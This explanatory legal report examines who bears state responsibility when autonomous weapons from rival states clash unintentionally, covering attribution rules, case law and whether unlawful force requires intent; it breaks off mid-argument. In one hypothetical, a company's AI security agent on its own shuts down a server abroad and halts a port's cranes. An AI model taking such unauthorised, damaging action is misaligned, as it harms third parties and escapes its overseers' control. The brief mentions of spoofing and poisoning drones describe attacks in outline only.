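# Who is responsible when the AI systems of different states start a conflict nobody chose

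## How two states' automated systems can start a fight, and what the law then asks

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. Its rules developed around human decisions, such as a general ordering a bombardment or a coastguard officer seizing a ship. Armed forces now field autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a person approving that particular attack. If two such weapons from different states met, they could exchange fire before anyone in either government knew, and the two governments would have to work out afterwards who was responsible for the damage. Most of the rules they would need already exist, but hardly any state has applied them to a machine's mistake, and lawyers disagree about what several of them require.

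### Two drone fleets meet

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser to the US National Security Council, wrote a short scenario that isolates the problem. State A and State B each operate a fleet of armed underwater drones. Each state built and trained its fleet separately, tested it in conditions it believed were realistic, and did not expect it to encounter another unmanned fleet. The two fleets meet just outside A's territorial sea, the belt of water up to 12 nautical miles wide over which a coastal state has sovereignty.

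1. A's drones detect B's and move slowly closer. They switch on active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and reads the echoes, to record the strangers' electronic signatures and weapons.
2. B trained its drones to jam any adversary's active sonar, so they flood the water with noise.
3. A trained its drones to class acoustic jamming as hostile and to fire warning shots near the source. They fire.
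4. B built its drones to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction. They launch missiles at each of A's drones and sink them.

Every drone worked as designed, and each of the four rules could be justified on its own. In two companion scenarios, Deeks describes a malfunctioning fleet that sinks two warships passing peacefully, and a fleet whose training data a rival state has corrupted. Here the fight results from two designs that fit together badly, and an investigator would find no defect or sabotage. The military calls this an unintended engagement, meaning an attack by an autonomous system that the people who built or deployed it did not intend. The term applies even though B wanted its drones to shoot back at attackers, because B did not want this fight.

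Deeks's scenario ends with A's drones sunk and no losses to any state other than A and B. This report adds a bystander to her scenario. A stray missile from B's salvo hits a ferry registered in State C and causes $100 million of damage. C had no drones in the water and did nothing to set off the exchange. B will point out that A fired first, and A will reply that the missile was B's. Both can truthfully tell C that no official on either side decided to attack anyone.

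### Why such loops arise

None of the four steps requires advanced AI. The problem is that each rule's author had to guess how an unfamiliar system would classify the resulting act. A warning shot works only if the other side recognises it as a warning. A's engineers chose a signal that human crews understand, but B's engineers programmed their drones to respond to all incoming fire in the same way. Testing the two systems against each other would have quickly exposed the mismatch, but rival navies do not share their software.

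In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), the legal scholar Nathan Leys argues that neither of two rival states can predict how its own weapon's behaviour will register with the other's, because rivals are unlikely to share algorithms and no two countries will train their weapons in exactly the same way. He adds that the most capable systems may be the hardest to interpret. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go only by playing itself. It beat a predecessor trained on human games by 100 games to none, using strategies that experts described as previously unknown. This is a fair worry about future weapons, but much less capable machines could produce the drone encounter.

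Human crews misread signals too. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. As Leys recounts, the crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days and believed the Americans were trying to kill them. They had nuclear torpedoes and the authority to fire them without asking Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe the submarine was under attack and refused his consent, which was enough under Soviet procedure to stop the launch. The crew's misreading was much like the one in step 4, but the 1962 procedure gave someone a chance to question it.

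States have good reasons for removing that point. A sailor cannot shoot down a dozen incoming missiles by hand, so putting a computer in charge of the defences may save the ship. Seawater also blocks most radio signals, so an underwater drone on patrol cannot easily get instructions.

The popular name for a conflict that starts this way, "flash war", comes from finance. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped around 10 percent off the Dow Jones Industrial Average within minutes. Leys also cites two pricing programs on Amazon that pushed the price of a textbook about flies up to 23.7 million dollars. In September 2018 Paul Scharre, one of the main drafters of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, applied the idea to war in *A Million Mistakes a Second*, published in Foreign Policy. He noted that stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend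 trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent. Two months later the analyst Ulrike Franke similarly warned that flash crashes could turn into "flash wars".

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania argues that if a crash could happen in a tightly regulated market, a war could erupt even more rapidly among military systems that face adversaries in unstructured surroundings. Its point about regulation is sound, but its point about speed is less convincing. An order to sell shares takes microseconds and is easy to repeat. A drone has to swim into range and carries few missiles, and the loop ends once A's fleet is sunk. Unless other automated systems are connected to that loop, the likelier result is a short exchange that leaves two governments with a crisis, and how large it grows would still depend largely on people.

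The Forge, an Australian defence publication, reports that proponents of autonomous weapons consider them non-escalatory because they reduce the risk to military personnel. This is partly right, since A lost machines but no sailors, and a government can tolerate the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew. But as Scharre has argued, the lower risk also tempts states to send these weapons into tense places where they would hesitate to send people. Nor does removing the crew from a drone make passengers on a nearby ferry any safer. Leys thinks that with the right rules autonomous weapons could even reduce unintended escalation, and he proposes that in some circumstances they should have to take a first hit before firing back. If B had adopted that rule, the encounter would have ended at step 3, because A's warning shots hit nothing.

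### What has happened by late 2026

Weapons with some autonomy have been in service for years. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, searches for radar emissions and dives on their source. Leys cites a 2016 survey that counted more than 280 weapon systems with some autonomous capability. The new development is two reports from Ukraine that drones have killed people whom no human operator had picked out.

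The earlier incident took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) first made it public on 10 June. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes how Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line in what their supplier called "Terminator mode", in which the software was meant to find and attack any target inside a set area. All of this comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) relays his account that piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers.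 The case therefore rests on one supplier's word about a single test, and on his inference from the bodies that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers. It is plausible, and the international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats it as probably the first time that autonomous drones killed humans.

The evidence for the later incident is better. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, sets out why Ukrainian investigators believe that no operator was steering:

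- The drones carried cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, and none of the six was transmitting.
- Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but they are available through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports.
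- The memory of the minicomputer was unencrypted. Experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and they said its code showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

An operator apparently sends such a drone towards a place, such as a petrol station, and the software chooses what to hit there, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The technical findings come from one side in the war. The New York Times did not show the wreck of the drone from the deadly strike, though its reporters photographed the same module in two other drones.

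Neither incident was a flash war. People had started the war and launched the drones, and no opposing machine's reaction set off the killing. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a later ground assault on the same front, in November, which Russia answered with robots of its own and beat back. Ukraine chose to send its robots, in a war already in its fifth year. An older case involved errors by one side's automation alone. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries mistook American or British jets for hostile targets on three occasions.

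No documented armed clash between states appears to have begun through the interaction of automated systems alone. Leys knew of none in 2020, and Erskine and Miller, in *Computer says, “war”* (January 2026), still described volatile interactions between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles as something that could occur. But such a clash could go unreported, because two navies that lost drones in deep water would have few witnesses and little reason to publish their logs. The component that was missing for longest, a cheap weapon that picks its own target, is now in use, and the drone scenario needs only two such weapons from states that are not yet at war.

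### The legal vocabulary

Law affects such an encounter well before any case reaches court. A navy with competent legal advice may decline to deploy a system whose first shot would be unlawful, and engineers may write legal limits into the software. Leys also points to public opinion, since people who see themselves as victims of unlawful violence are more willing to go to war than people who think their own government broke the law.

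The main text is the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) defines an internationally wrongful act in Article 2 as an action or omission that "is attributable to the State under international law" and amounts to "a breach of an international obligation of the State". Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every such act.

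Attribution, the first element, means treating conduct as the state's own in law. Engineers and journalists also use the word to mean finding out who did something. Sonar recordings and a serial number might prove that the missile in the ferry's hull came from one of B's drones, but the legal question is whether what that drone did counts as an act of B.

Breach, the second element, means that the conduct does not meet an obligation. A state can commit a wrong by omission, for example by not testing its drones against other drones if it had a duty to do so. Article 2 does not mention intention, fault or damage, although particular obligations may require them. A state that promised in a treaty to enact a uniform law breaks its promise by not enacting it, even if nobody suffers a loss. In the ferry case, therefore, the 100 million dollars mainly affects what C can recover, and A's warning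 shots could be wrongful even though they hit nothing.

Lawyers call a state's obligations, such as a ban on firing at another state's ships, primary rules. Secondary rules determine what follows from a violation: whether the shot counts as the state's, whether the state has an excuse, and what it owes. The Commission kept almost entirely to secondary rules. In the general commentary printed in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2008), it explains that the Articles do not attempt to define the content of the obligations. This causes much of the trouble in the drone case, because how careful a state has to be before it lets a machine fire, and whether an honest mistake makes a difference, depend largely on the primary rules. The Articles give no general answer to either question.

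Two bodies of primary rules matter most. The first, the law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*), governs whether a state may resort to force at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack (preserved by Article 51), authorisation by the UN Security Council, and the consent of the state on whose territory the force is used. Customary law also requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate.

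The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how force may be used once fighting begins. It requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, to avoid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. A separate body of law governs whether a state may use force at all, and a state can comply with one and violate the other. Sinking A's drones raises little difficulty under the law of armed conflict because they were military objects, but B may have had no right to open fire. The ferry raises questions under both bodies of law, because B also had to take precautions against hitting civilian shipping.

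Governments have given most of their attention to the law of armed conflict. Leys found that the papers the United States, Russia and China submitted to the main UN expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018 did not address the legality of starting a conflict. Neither did the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Erskine and Miller see the same preoccupation with the conduct of war among scholars and officials in 2026.

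Criminal law is a separate matter because it deals with individuals. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators had selected a category of target and not a specific victim. He thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a system kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Writers on autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap, meaning harm that no state, company or person can be held to answer for. His argument is strongest for individuals, since international criminal law generally requires intent. It does not automatically apply to states, which may be responsible even where nobody has committed a crime.

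### The questions a tribunal would ask

Suppose C brings a claim against both A and B over the ferry. No state has to appear before an international court without its consent, so suppose too that all three have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The judges would work through roughly the following list.

1. What happened? They need to know which drone fired which missile and what its software had registered beforehand. Most of that evidence sits in logs that A and B control, or in wreckage on the seabed.
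2. Is the drone's conduct the conduct of the state? Articles 4 to 11 cover the acts of state organs, of persons and entities that exercise governmental authority, and of private groups under a state's direction. Their drafters did not have software in mind.
3. What did each state owe to C, and did its conduct fall short? If the obligation is the ban on force, the judges must decide whether a state can "use force" against a ship that nobody meant to hit.
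4. Does a reasonable mistake change the answer? B's drones reacted to shots that really were fired, but the shots were warnings.
5. Does either state have an excuse? Article 21 covers lawful self-defence. Article 23 covers force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes compliance materially impossible, and it is closed to a state whose own conduct brought the situation about. Deeks tentatively thinks that it would fail for both. Even a good excuse leaves open, under Article 27, whether the state must compensate for material loss.
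6. Who caused the damage? B's missile did the harm, but without A's warning shots B's drones would not have fired, and without B's jamming A's would not have either.
7. Did A or B fail earlier to take the care that a reasonable state would have taken? This is the test of due diligence. It shifts attention from the minutes of the encounter to the months of design and testing before it, and to how each state behaved once it knew.
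8. If nobody committed a wrong, does some other rule still require payment? Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault, exists in a few corners of international law.
9. What must the responsible state do, and can C make it pay? The companies that built the drones would not be parties to a case between states, so any claim against them would need another court.

A and B also have claims against each other. When A's government learns that its fleet is gone, it cannot wait for a court to rule on whether the law allows it to strike back. It has to decide that itself, perhaps within hours and on poor information.

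## When a machine's act counts as the state's act

To hold B responsible for the missiles, A or C must show that firing them was legally B's act. A state can act only through people and organisations, and the Articles on State Responsibility list those whose conduct counts as the state's.

In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published in 2025, European and Chinese lawyers distinguish legal, technical and political attribution. Political attribution is when one government publicly blames another. Only legal attribution can establish a wrongful act. We assume for now that everyone knows whose system fired.

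### The armed forces and other organs

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Armed forces are the standard example. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies the rule to operations that the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armies conduct with AI. If a Russian army unit launched the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the attack was Russia's act even though nobody was steering it.

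The same goes for an intelligence agency that releases software. Samuli Haataja, a lecturer at Griffith Law School, discusses such cases, including Stuxnet and Mayhem, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*. Stuxnet was a computer worm discovered in 2010 after it had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Once inside the plant's systems, it worked without live instructions from its makers. Mayhem was a program that defended its own server while attacking others, and its choices about which weaknesses to patch often surprised its developers. Haataja regards both as tools because people set the goal and wrote the code. In his view, autonomy changes the form of their control but doesn't end it. If a state organ uses such a tool, the act counts as the state's, regardless of which agency used it or whether the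 purpose was attack or defence.

Under Article 7, officials' conduct is attributable to the state even when they disobey orders, as long as they were acting in their official capacity. The classic case is that of Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from him, took him to their barracks and later killed him. An arbitral decision of 1929 held Mexico responsible, whatever the soldiers' orders had been, because they had worn uniforms and used army premises. A modern counterpart would be an officer who, against orders, extends the patrol area of A's drones into a shipping lane.

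Purely private conduct falls outside the rule, but it can be hard to recognise with software because there is no uniform to look for. Haataja imagines an official who secretly alters Stuxnet so that it also disrupts a competitor of his family's business. The worm would still use servers and communication channels known to belong to a particular state, and Haataja thinks this would usually make the operation look official.

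Article 7's rule on exceeding authority applies to the official who uses a drone, not to the drone itself, so Haataja asks whether the official appeared to be acting for the state in using the tool. B therefore cannot avoid attribution by showing that its drones behaved in a way nobody expected from their training.

In an armed conflict, Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also makes each party responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. Some commentators think "all" includes what soldiers do as private individuals, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting officially or privately.

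### Contractors

Suppose B's navy had hired a company to run the fleet, and the company's employees had chosen the patrol area and switched on the weapons from a control room ashore. The employees are not state organs, but under Article 5 their conduct still counts as B's if B's law has empowered the company to exercise governmental authority and the company was acting in that capacity. The usual examples are private prison operators and airlines with powers over immigration. Using armed force at sea is at least as governmental as guarding prisoners, so C should have little trouble showing that the conduct counts as B's if the legal authorisation exists.

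Article 7 applies to these bodies too. Haataja describes a state authorising a company to carry out a cyberattack with a tool that learns from earlier attacks. The tool spreads to networks in other countries and does more damage than anyone intended. All of this is attributable to the state, though a ransomware feature that the company added to make money for itself would not be.

If a company only designed the drones and sold them to the navy, attribution to B under Article 4 rests on the conduct of the sailors who deployed them, not on the company's. Other bodies of law determine whether the manufacturer itself is liable.

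The harder case is a contractor that operates the system without any law giving it public powers. C would then have to rely on Article 8, which covers people who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A detailed contract can count as instructions. But Article 7 does not extend to Article 8, so the state can more easily disown acts that went beyond those instructions. Such acts are attributable to the state only if they were incidental to the mission and not clearly outside it. Haataja recounts two examples from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations. In the first, a company acting on a state's authority attacks another state's industrial control systems, and the malware spreads and damages systems in a third country. That damage is attributable to the state that authorized the attack. In the second,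 the company keeps the malware and uses it against a different state, and this new attack is not attributable to the authorizing state.

James Crawford, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur when it adopted the Articles, thought that where a state's instructions are ambiguous or open-ended, acts that conceivably fall within them may count as the state's. This could matter a good deal for AI, because operators often give an autonomous system a goal and let the software choose the method. If a navy tells a contractor to keep a strait clear with armed drones, then on Crawford's reading a wide range of ways of clearing it may count as the state's acts.

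### Private groups and "effective control"

Where there were no instructions, attribution under Article 8 usually depends on control, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, requires a high degree of it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had trained, financed and supplied with intelligence. It held that this general support did not make the abuses American acts, since the contras could have committed them without US control. For the abuses to count as American acts, the United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations in which they occurred.

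The Court confirmed the test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), which concerned Serbia's responsibility for the massacre at Srebrenica by Bosnian Serb forces. A state's instructions had to relate to each operation in which the violations occurred, not just to the group's activities in general. The judges also asked whether the forces depended so completely on Serbia that they were in effect one of its organs. The Court did not attribute the massacre to Serbia on either ground, but it held that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide.

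The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", in the *Tadić* case (1999). A state has overall control if it equips or finances a group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Zigane prefers this test for AI weapons in the hands of armed groups, because opaque software and weaker human control make it very hard to prove that a state directed a specific violation, whereas joint planning leaves traces. That is a sensible point about evidence, but the ICJ rejected the looser test for state responsibility in 2007. NATO CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre in Estonia, notes that even the test's supporters confine it to organised groups.

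Autonomy also makes it unclear when the state must have had control. A rebel group might release a program that then runs for months inside a closed network, where nobody can reach it. Haataja argues that the program's later acts are attributable to the state if it had effective control over the group when the group programmed and released it. This test works well for a program like Stuxnet, which had one target. It is harder to apply to an agent that pursues a broad goal and picks its own operations, because the ICJ requires control over each operation and nobody could have listed the operations at the time of release.

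Now take a case in which no state was involved. A security company based in A runs an AI agent that protects its customers' networks. The agent traces an intrusion to a server in B and shuts the server down, and a port in B stops working because the server also ran its cranes. No official in A knew about it. The company is not an organ of A, and no law gave it public powers. A's government may be its largest customer and may have paid for some of its research, but general support of that kind was not enough for attribution in *Nicaragua*. The *Tallinn Manual* takes the view that even supplying a group with malware would not give a state effective control over what the group did with it. The act could not be attributed to A under the looser *Tadić* test either, because A and the company did no joint planning.

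So no state answers for the shutdown under the law of state responsibility, unless B can show that A failed in some duty of its own to prevent it. Without such a strict test, governments would answer for whatever their residents and companies do abroad, and would have grounds to supervise all of it. But the high thresholds of control often make it difficult to attribute to a state the activities of hackers who work at arm's length from a government (Chatham House, 2026). A government that wanted deniability could use a friendly company's AI agent in a similar way, by making its wishes known without issuing instructions.

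Under Article 11, conduct that was private when it happened becomes the state's if the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held in 1980 that this made it an act of Iran. Praise alone is not enough. If A's president congratulated the company on its agent, B would have no claim on this basis. If A declared the operation its own and used its military cyber unit to shield the agent so that it could carry on, B probably would. A state can adopt some of an agent's operations and not others. Leaks do not count as adoption. US officials acknowledged a role in Stuxnet to the press, but Haataja reports the view of two other scholars that adoption must be explicit and come from the highest levels of government.

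### What the state did if nobody decided to fire

Navies ran both drone fleets, so Article 4 identifies whose conduct counts as the state's, but it doesn't specify which conduct to attribute. When a gunner shells a ship, the relevant conduct is obvious. In B's fleet no person fired the weapons, and scholars disagree about what a court should attribute to B.

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from the wording of the Articles and their commentary, which refer throughout to human beings, alone or in groups. She concludes that state responsibility requires human conduct that caused or helped to cause the breach. She then looks for such conduct in four situations.

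1. An operator really is in control, for example a soldier who uses object recognition as a visual aid and can also see the target. The operator's own conduct is what counts.
2. A weapon runs by itself once somebody has switched it on, like an air defence system in automatic mode. An operator may be able to abort an attack but has little time and little information. Boutin therefore relies on the people who decided to deploy the weapon and set its limits.
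3. Software recommends targets and a human approves them. If the software works too fast for the human to judge its advice, approval becomes a formality, and the better link is the decision to adopt the system.
4. A future system is so independent that its link to any human decision is too weak. Boutin suggests that a court could treat the system itself as an agent acting under the state's instructions or control, within Article 8. She is uneasy about this, because it implies that a machine is an actor in its own right, and she would rather keep humans in the role.

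B's drones belong in the second group. Their conduct counts as B's because B's officers sent them out armed, with a rule to shoot back. Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reaches the same result for B but thinks the reasoning is wrong. She mainly objects that causation has no place in attribution. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist whose reports shaped these rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". A state has no body and cannot physically act, so the law assigns it the conduct of people performing its functions. If those people use an autonomous weapon, the weapon is their tool, and an unintended engagement is part of the attack they carried out, just as a faulty shell landing in the wrong street would be.

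Gaeta also finds it hard to see why the decision to deploy would be a good enough cause in the second and third situations but not in the fourth. Boutin's fallback on Article 8 would also fail to cover a machine that exceeds its instructions. She invokes Article 7 for that case, but Article 7 does not apply to conduct attributed under Article 8.

Armed forces already disclose little about how they choose targets. If a state could also argue that a strike was not its act because its software had done something inexplicable, outsiders would have even less chance of establishing a violation.

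Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, tests the law on a different case. State Alpha guards a base with an automatic gun that detects armed people who ignore warnings. Villagers flee towards the base at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves from a militia, and the gun fires on them without human approval. Pacholska has no doubt that Alpha is responsible, because its commander, an organ of the state, chose to use the weapon, and nobody needs to prove a causal link or a guilty mind.

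She worries about what this does to the commander, whose decision has become the wrongful act. Suppose the gun had passed its legal review and the army had tested it in very similar conditions, but it failed anyway. Disciplining the commander for that seems unfair. She therefore proposes that courts treat the most autonomous weapons as agents of the state, much like its organs, so that their conduct would be attributable to the state directly. She borrows the idea from a 1949 ICJ opinion, which defined an agent of the United Nations broadly as any person through whom it acts. Her category covers only weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework and whose attacks nobody can stop once they have begun. No such weapons existed when she wrote, and she says her proposal is a suggestion for how the law might develop, which nobody has used in practice. The drones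 in the running example would not qualify, because they follow rules that their navies trained into them.

The choice between these accounts could decide C's case over the ferry. Suppose B's admiral tested the fleet carefully and sent it to patrol waters where it had every right to be. If B's only act was the deployment, B can argue that it did nothing wrong. If launching the missile was also B's act, then B fired on a ship that had done nothing to it, and B needs an excuse. Under Boutin's account, a court could still treat the launch as B's act, because she uses the deployment to attribute the harmful conduct that followed. But Pacholska's reading of current law makes B's argument easier, because it places the wrong in the commander's decision.

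Gaeta's account seems the best reading of the Articles as they stand. It follows the Commission's refusal to base attribution on causation, and it attributes the launch to B without blaming a careful admiral or inventing a new kind of agent. It does have to be extended to fit this case, because she writes mainly about attacks that armed forces launch deliberately and that then go astray, whereas B's officers sent out only a patrol. Her general principle, that it is enough for people acting for the state to have deployed the system, covers a patrol too, but no court has yet had to take that step.

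### Could more autonomy break the link?

The international lawyer Jaemin Lee thinks the matter is less settled. Rohit Gupta, who opposes Lee's argument in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), quotes him as saying that state responsibility will depend on how the question of "the nature of AI" is resolved. Lee argues that systems may one day escape human control so far that the law has to recognise them as persons, and that it would then be problematic to hold owners responsible for acts they neither knew of nor controlled.

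Article 4 does not require a government to know about or control what its organs do. Mexico was responsible for what its soldiers did to Caire even though its government did not know about it. Soldiers are legal persons and far more autonomous than any drone, but neither fact prevents their conduct from being attributed to the state. Haataja argues that a government cannot shed responsibility simply by giving its software legal personality, because status in domestic law does not settle the matter. Software that depends completely on the state and merely serves as its instrument can still count as a state organ in fact, and Article 5 applies if the state has given it public powers.

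Gupta objects to that last step. He argues that the drafters of the Articles had humans in mind whenever they wrote "organ" or "entity", and that neither Haataja nor Pacholska offers a legal basis for including machines. He would rather base responsibility on the human decision to deploy and, where that fails, on a state's duty to prevent harm from systems under its jurisdiction. His criticism is fair as a description of present law, but it does little to weaken Haataja's main argument, which treats software as a tool and does not depend on machines being organs. Gupta is less fair to Boutin. He says she absolves the state in her fourth situation, but she proposes Article 8 to keep the state responsible.

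Governments have so far sided with the optimists. In 2022, a UN expert group on autonomous weapons stressed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that may involve these weapons. That is reassuring but slightly circular, since an act has to be attributable to a state before it can be that state's wrongful act. Lee's doubt is strongest where there is no fleet and no commander. Gupta concedes that software moving freely across borders might one day have such loose ties to any country that attribution becomes questionable, though a navy's drones have much closer ties to a state.

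### Hijacked drones

B has one argument about attribution that would be worth making. It could say that another state, D, had taken over its fleet.

The Articles contain no special rule for hijacked weapons, so the general rules apply. If officers in D's cyber command broke into the fleet's control system and ordered the launch, the strike was D's act, because the officers are organs of D and B's missiles were their tool. B's navy deployed the drones, but deployment alone does not make the strike B's act as well, just as an army is not responsible for shells that the enemy fires from a captured gun. It helps to ask, as Gaeta does, whose function the weapon was performing, and during the takeover it was performing D's. B might still be responsible for a separate wrong, leaving its fleet badly protected.

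Most interference would fall short of a takeover. *The Legality of Electromagnetic Interference with Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (Reynolds and Nasu, 2025) describes two common methods, jamming radio signals and "spoofing", which means sending false ones. If D played the sound of incoming fire into the water and B's drones launched as B had trained them to, the launch would be B's act because they were B's drones on B's patrol. D's act would be the deception. The launch should also count as B's act if D had corrupted the training data months earlier and B's navy then deployed the fleet unaware. In both cases, the deception may still matter when a court considers mistake.

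Taking over a drone will sometimes be hard to distinguish from fooling it, for example if D changed a single setting that controls what the drones treat as hostile. B would also have a strong motive to claim a takeover after an embarrassing accident, and it would hold the logs that could disprove the claim.

### The two fleets

Unless the drones were hijacked, neither A nor B can seriously dispute that their acts are attributable to the state that deployed them. Their navies sent the drones out, and navies are state organs. A's approach, use of sonar and warning shots were therefore acts of A, while the jamming, the missiles that sank A's fleet and the missile that struck the ferry were acts of B. This holds even though private companies may have written the software, the officers on watch were asleep, and neither side expected to meet another unmanned fleet.

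C can therefore tell the court that B fired a missile into its ferry. B's lawyers would do better to concede this and argue that a state does not "use force" against a ship it never meant to hit.

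## Whether force has to be intended to be unlawful

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires states to refrain from force and doesn't mention intention. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, whether intention is required depends on the primary rule, which here is Article 2(4). Lawyers call responsibility subjective where a rule requires intention or negligence, and objective where the conduct and its results are enough.

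For decades it hardly mattered whether force had to be intended to be unlawful, because a state that shelled its neighbour nearly always meant to. Most scholars who have considered the question think that only intended force breaches Article 2(4). Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, argues that unintended force can breach it too.

### Three meanings of intent

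Buchan points out that a requirement of intent could mean any of three things.

- Specific intent: the state meant to hit a particular target in another state, and did hit it.
- Hostile intent: the state meant to use force against that other state, even if it then hit the wrong building there. The few writers who go into detail mostly favour this version.
- General intent: the state meant to use force against someone, and answers for the damage wherever the weapon lands.

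The choice matters when a weapon does something its owner did not want:

| | Wrong target in the state it meant to attack | Stray hit on a third state | Malfunction fires a weapon nobody meant to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| General intent | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| No intent required | Breach | Breach | Breach |

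The last row is Buchan's own view, which he limits to harm the state caused. He takes this to exclude accidents that no reasonable state would have foreseen.

A state has no mind, so a court that required intent would have to find it in a person whose conduct counts as the state's. Normally that person is the soldier who fires or the commander who gives the order. In an unintended engagement between AI systems, nobody fires or gives the order, so the court would have to look at what the people who trained and deployed the system intended.

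### Why most writers require intent

Olivier Corten and Christian Henderson, who have each written a book on the law of force, take the majority view that Article 2(4) prohibits only intentional force. For Corten, using force against a state means trying to make it do or stop doing something, which nobody does by accident. The wording of Article 2(4) slightly supports this view, since "refrain" would be an odd word to use about a malfunction.

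Supporters of an intent requirement also point to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". A war that serves a policy is deliberate, and if Article 2(4) took over from the Pact, it may have kept that requirement.

Another argument for requiring intent starts from the ban on intervention, which forbids states from coercing one another over matters that each may decide for itself, such as its political system. Henderson calls unintentional coercion "something of a misnomer". In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ described coercion as particularly obvious when an intervention uses force. If force is one kind of intervention, it too must be intentional. Supporters also argue that a government can hardly threaten another without meaning to, and that force should be read the same way because Article 2(4) bans both in the same sentence.

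Corten's evidence from practice is more persuasive. In 1965 a pilot from the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) attacked the Federation of South Arabia by mistake. In 1968 Swiss artillery on exercise dropped five shells on Liechtenstein. Nobody invoked Article 2(4) in either case. Governments negotiating the UN definition of aggression, adopted in 1974, agreed that an attack made in error would not qualify. But aggression is only the gravest form of unlawful force, as Corten accepts. A victim may also keep quiet about Article 2(4) for reasons unrelated to its view of the law. Liechtenstein, for example, had little to gain from accusing Switzerland of breaking the UN Charter.

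Buchan counts Erin Pobjie among the majority, but her position is more flexible. In the Lieber Institute's *Regulating Military Force Series*, she proposes that a court should decide whether an act is a use of force by weighing several of its features together, rather than by requiring a fixed set of elements. Hostile intent can make up for weakness in the other features. On this approach, B's lack of hostility towards C would count in B's favour, but the damage to the ferry might outweigh it.

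### The case for responsibility without intent

Buchan answers each of the majority's arguments. The Pact banned war, whereas the Charter bans force, a wider term. The rules on intervention and force began as one but later separated, and the rules on intervention now deal with coercion while those on force deal with violence. A state that lands troops to rescue its citizens from a civil war, for example, may use force without trying to change any decision of the local government. Threats and force appear in the same sentence of the Charter, but each has its own conditions.

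These replies seem right. They remove reasons for reading intent into Article 2(4), but a court would still want some positive reason to leave it out. Buchan offers several. The Charter's drafting records describe an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition", which fits badly with an exception for accidents. He also lists cases that a requirement of intent or negligence could leave uncovered:

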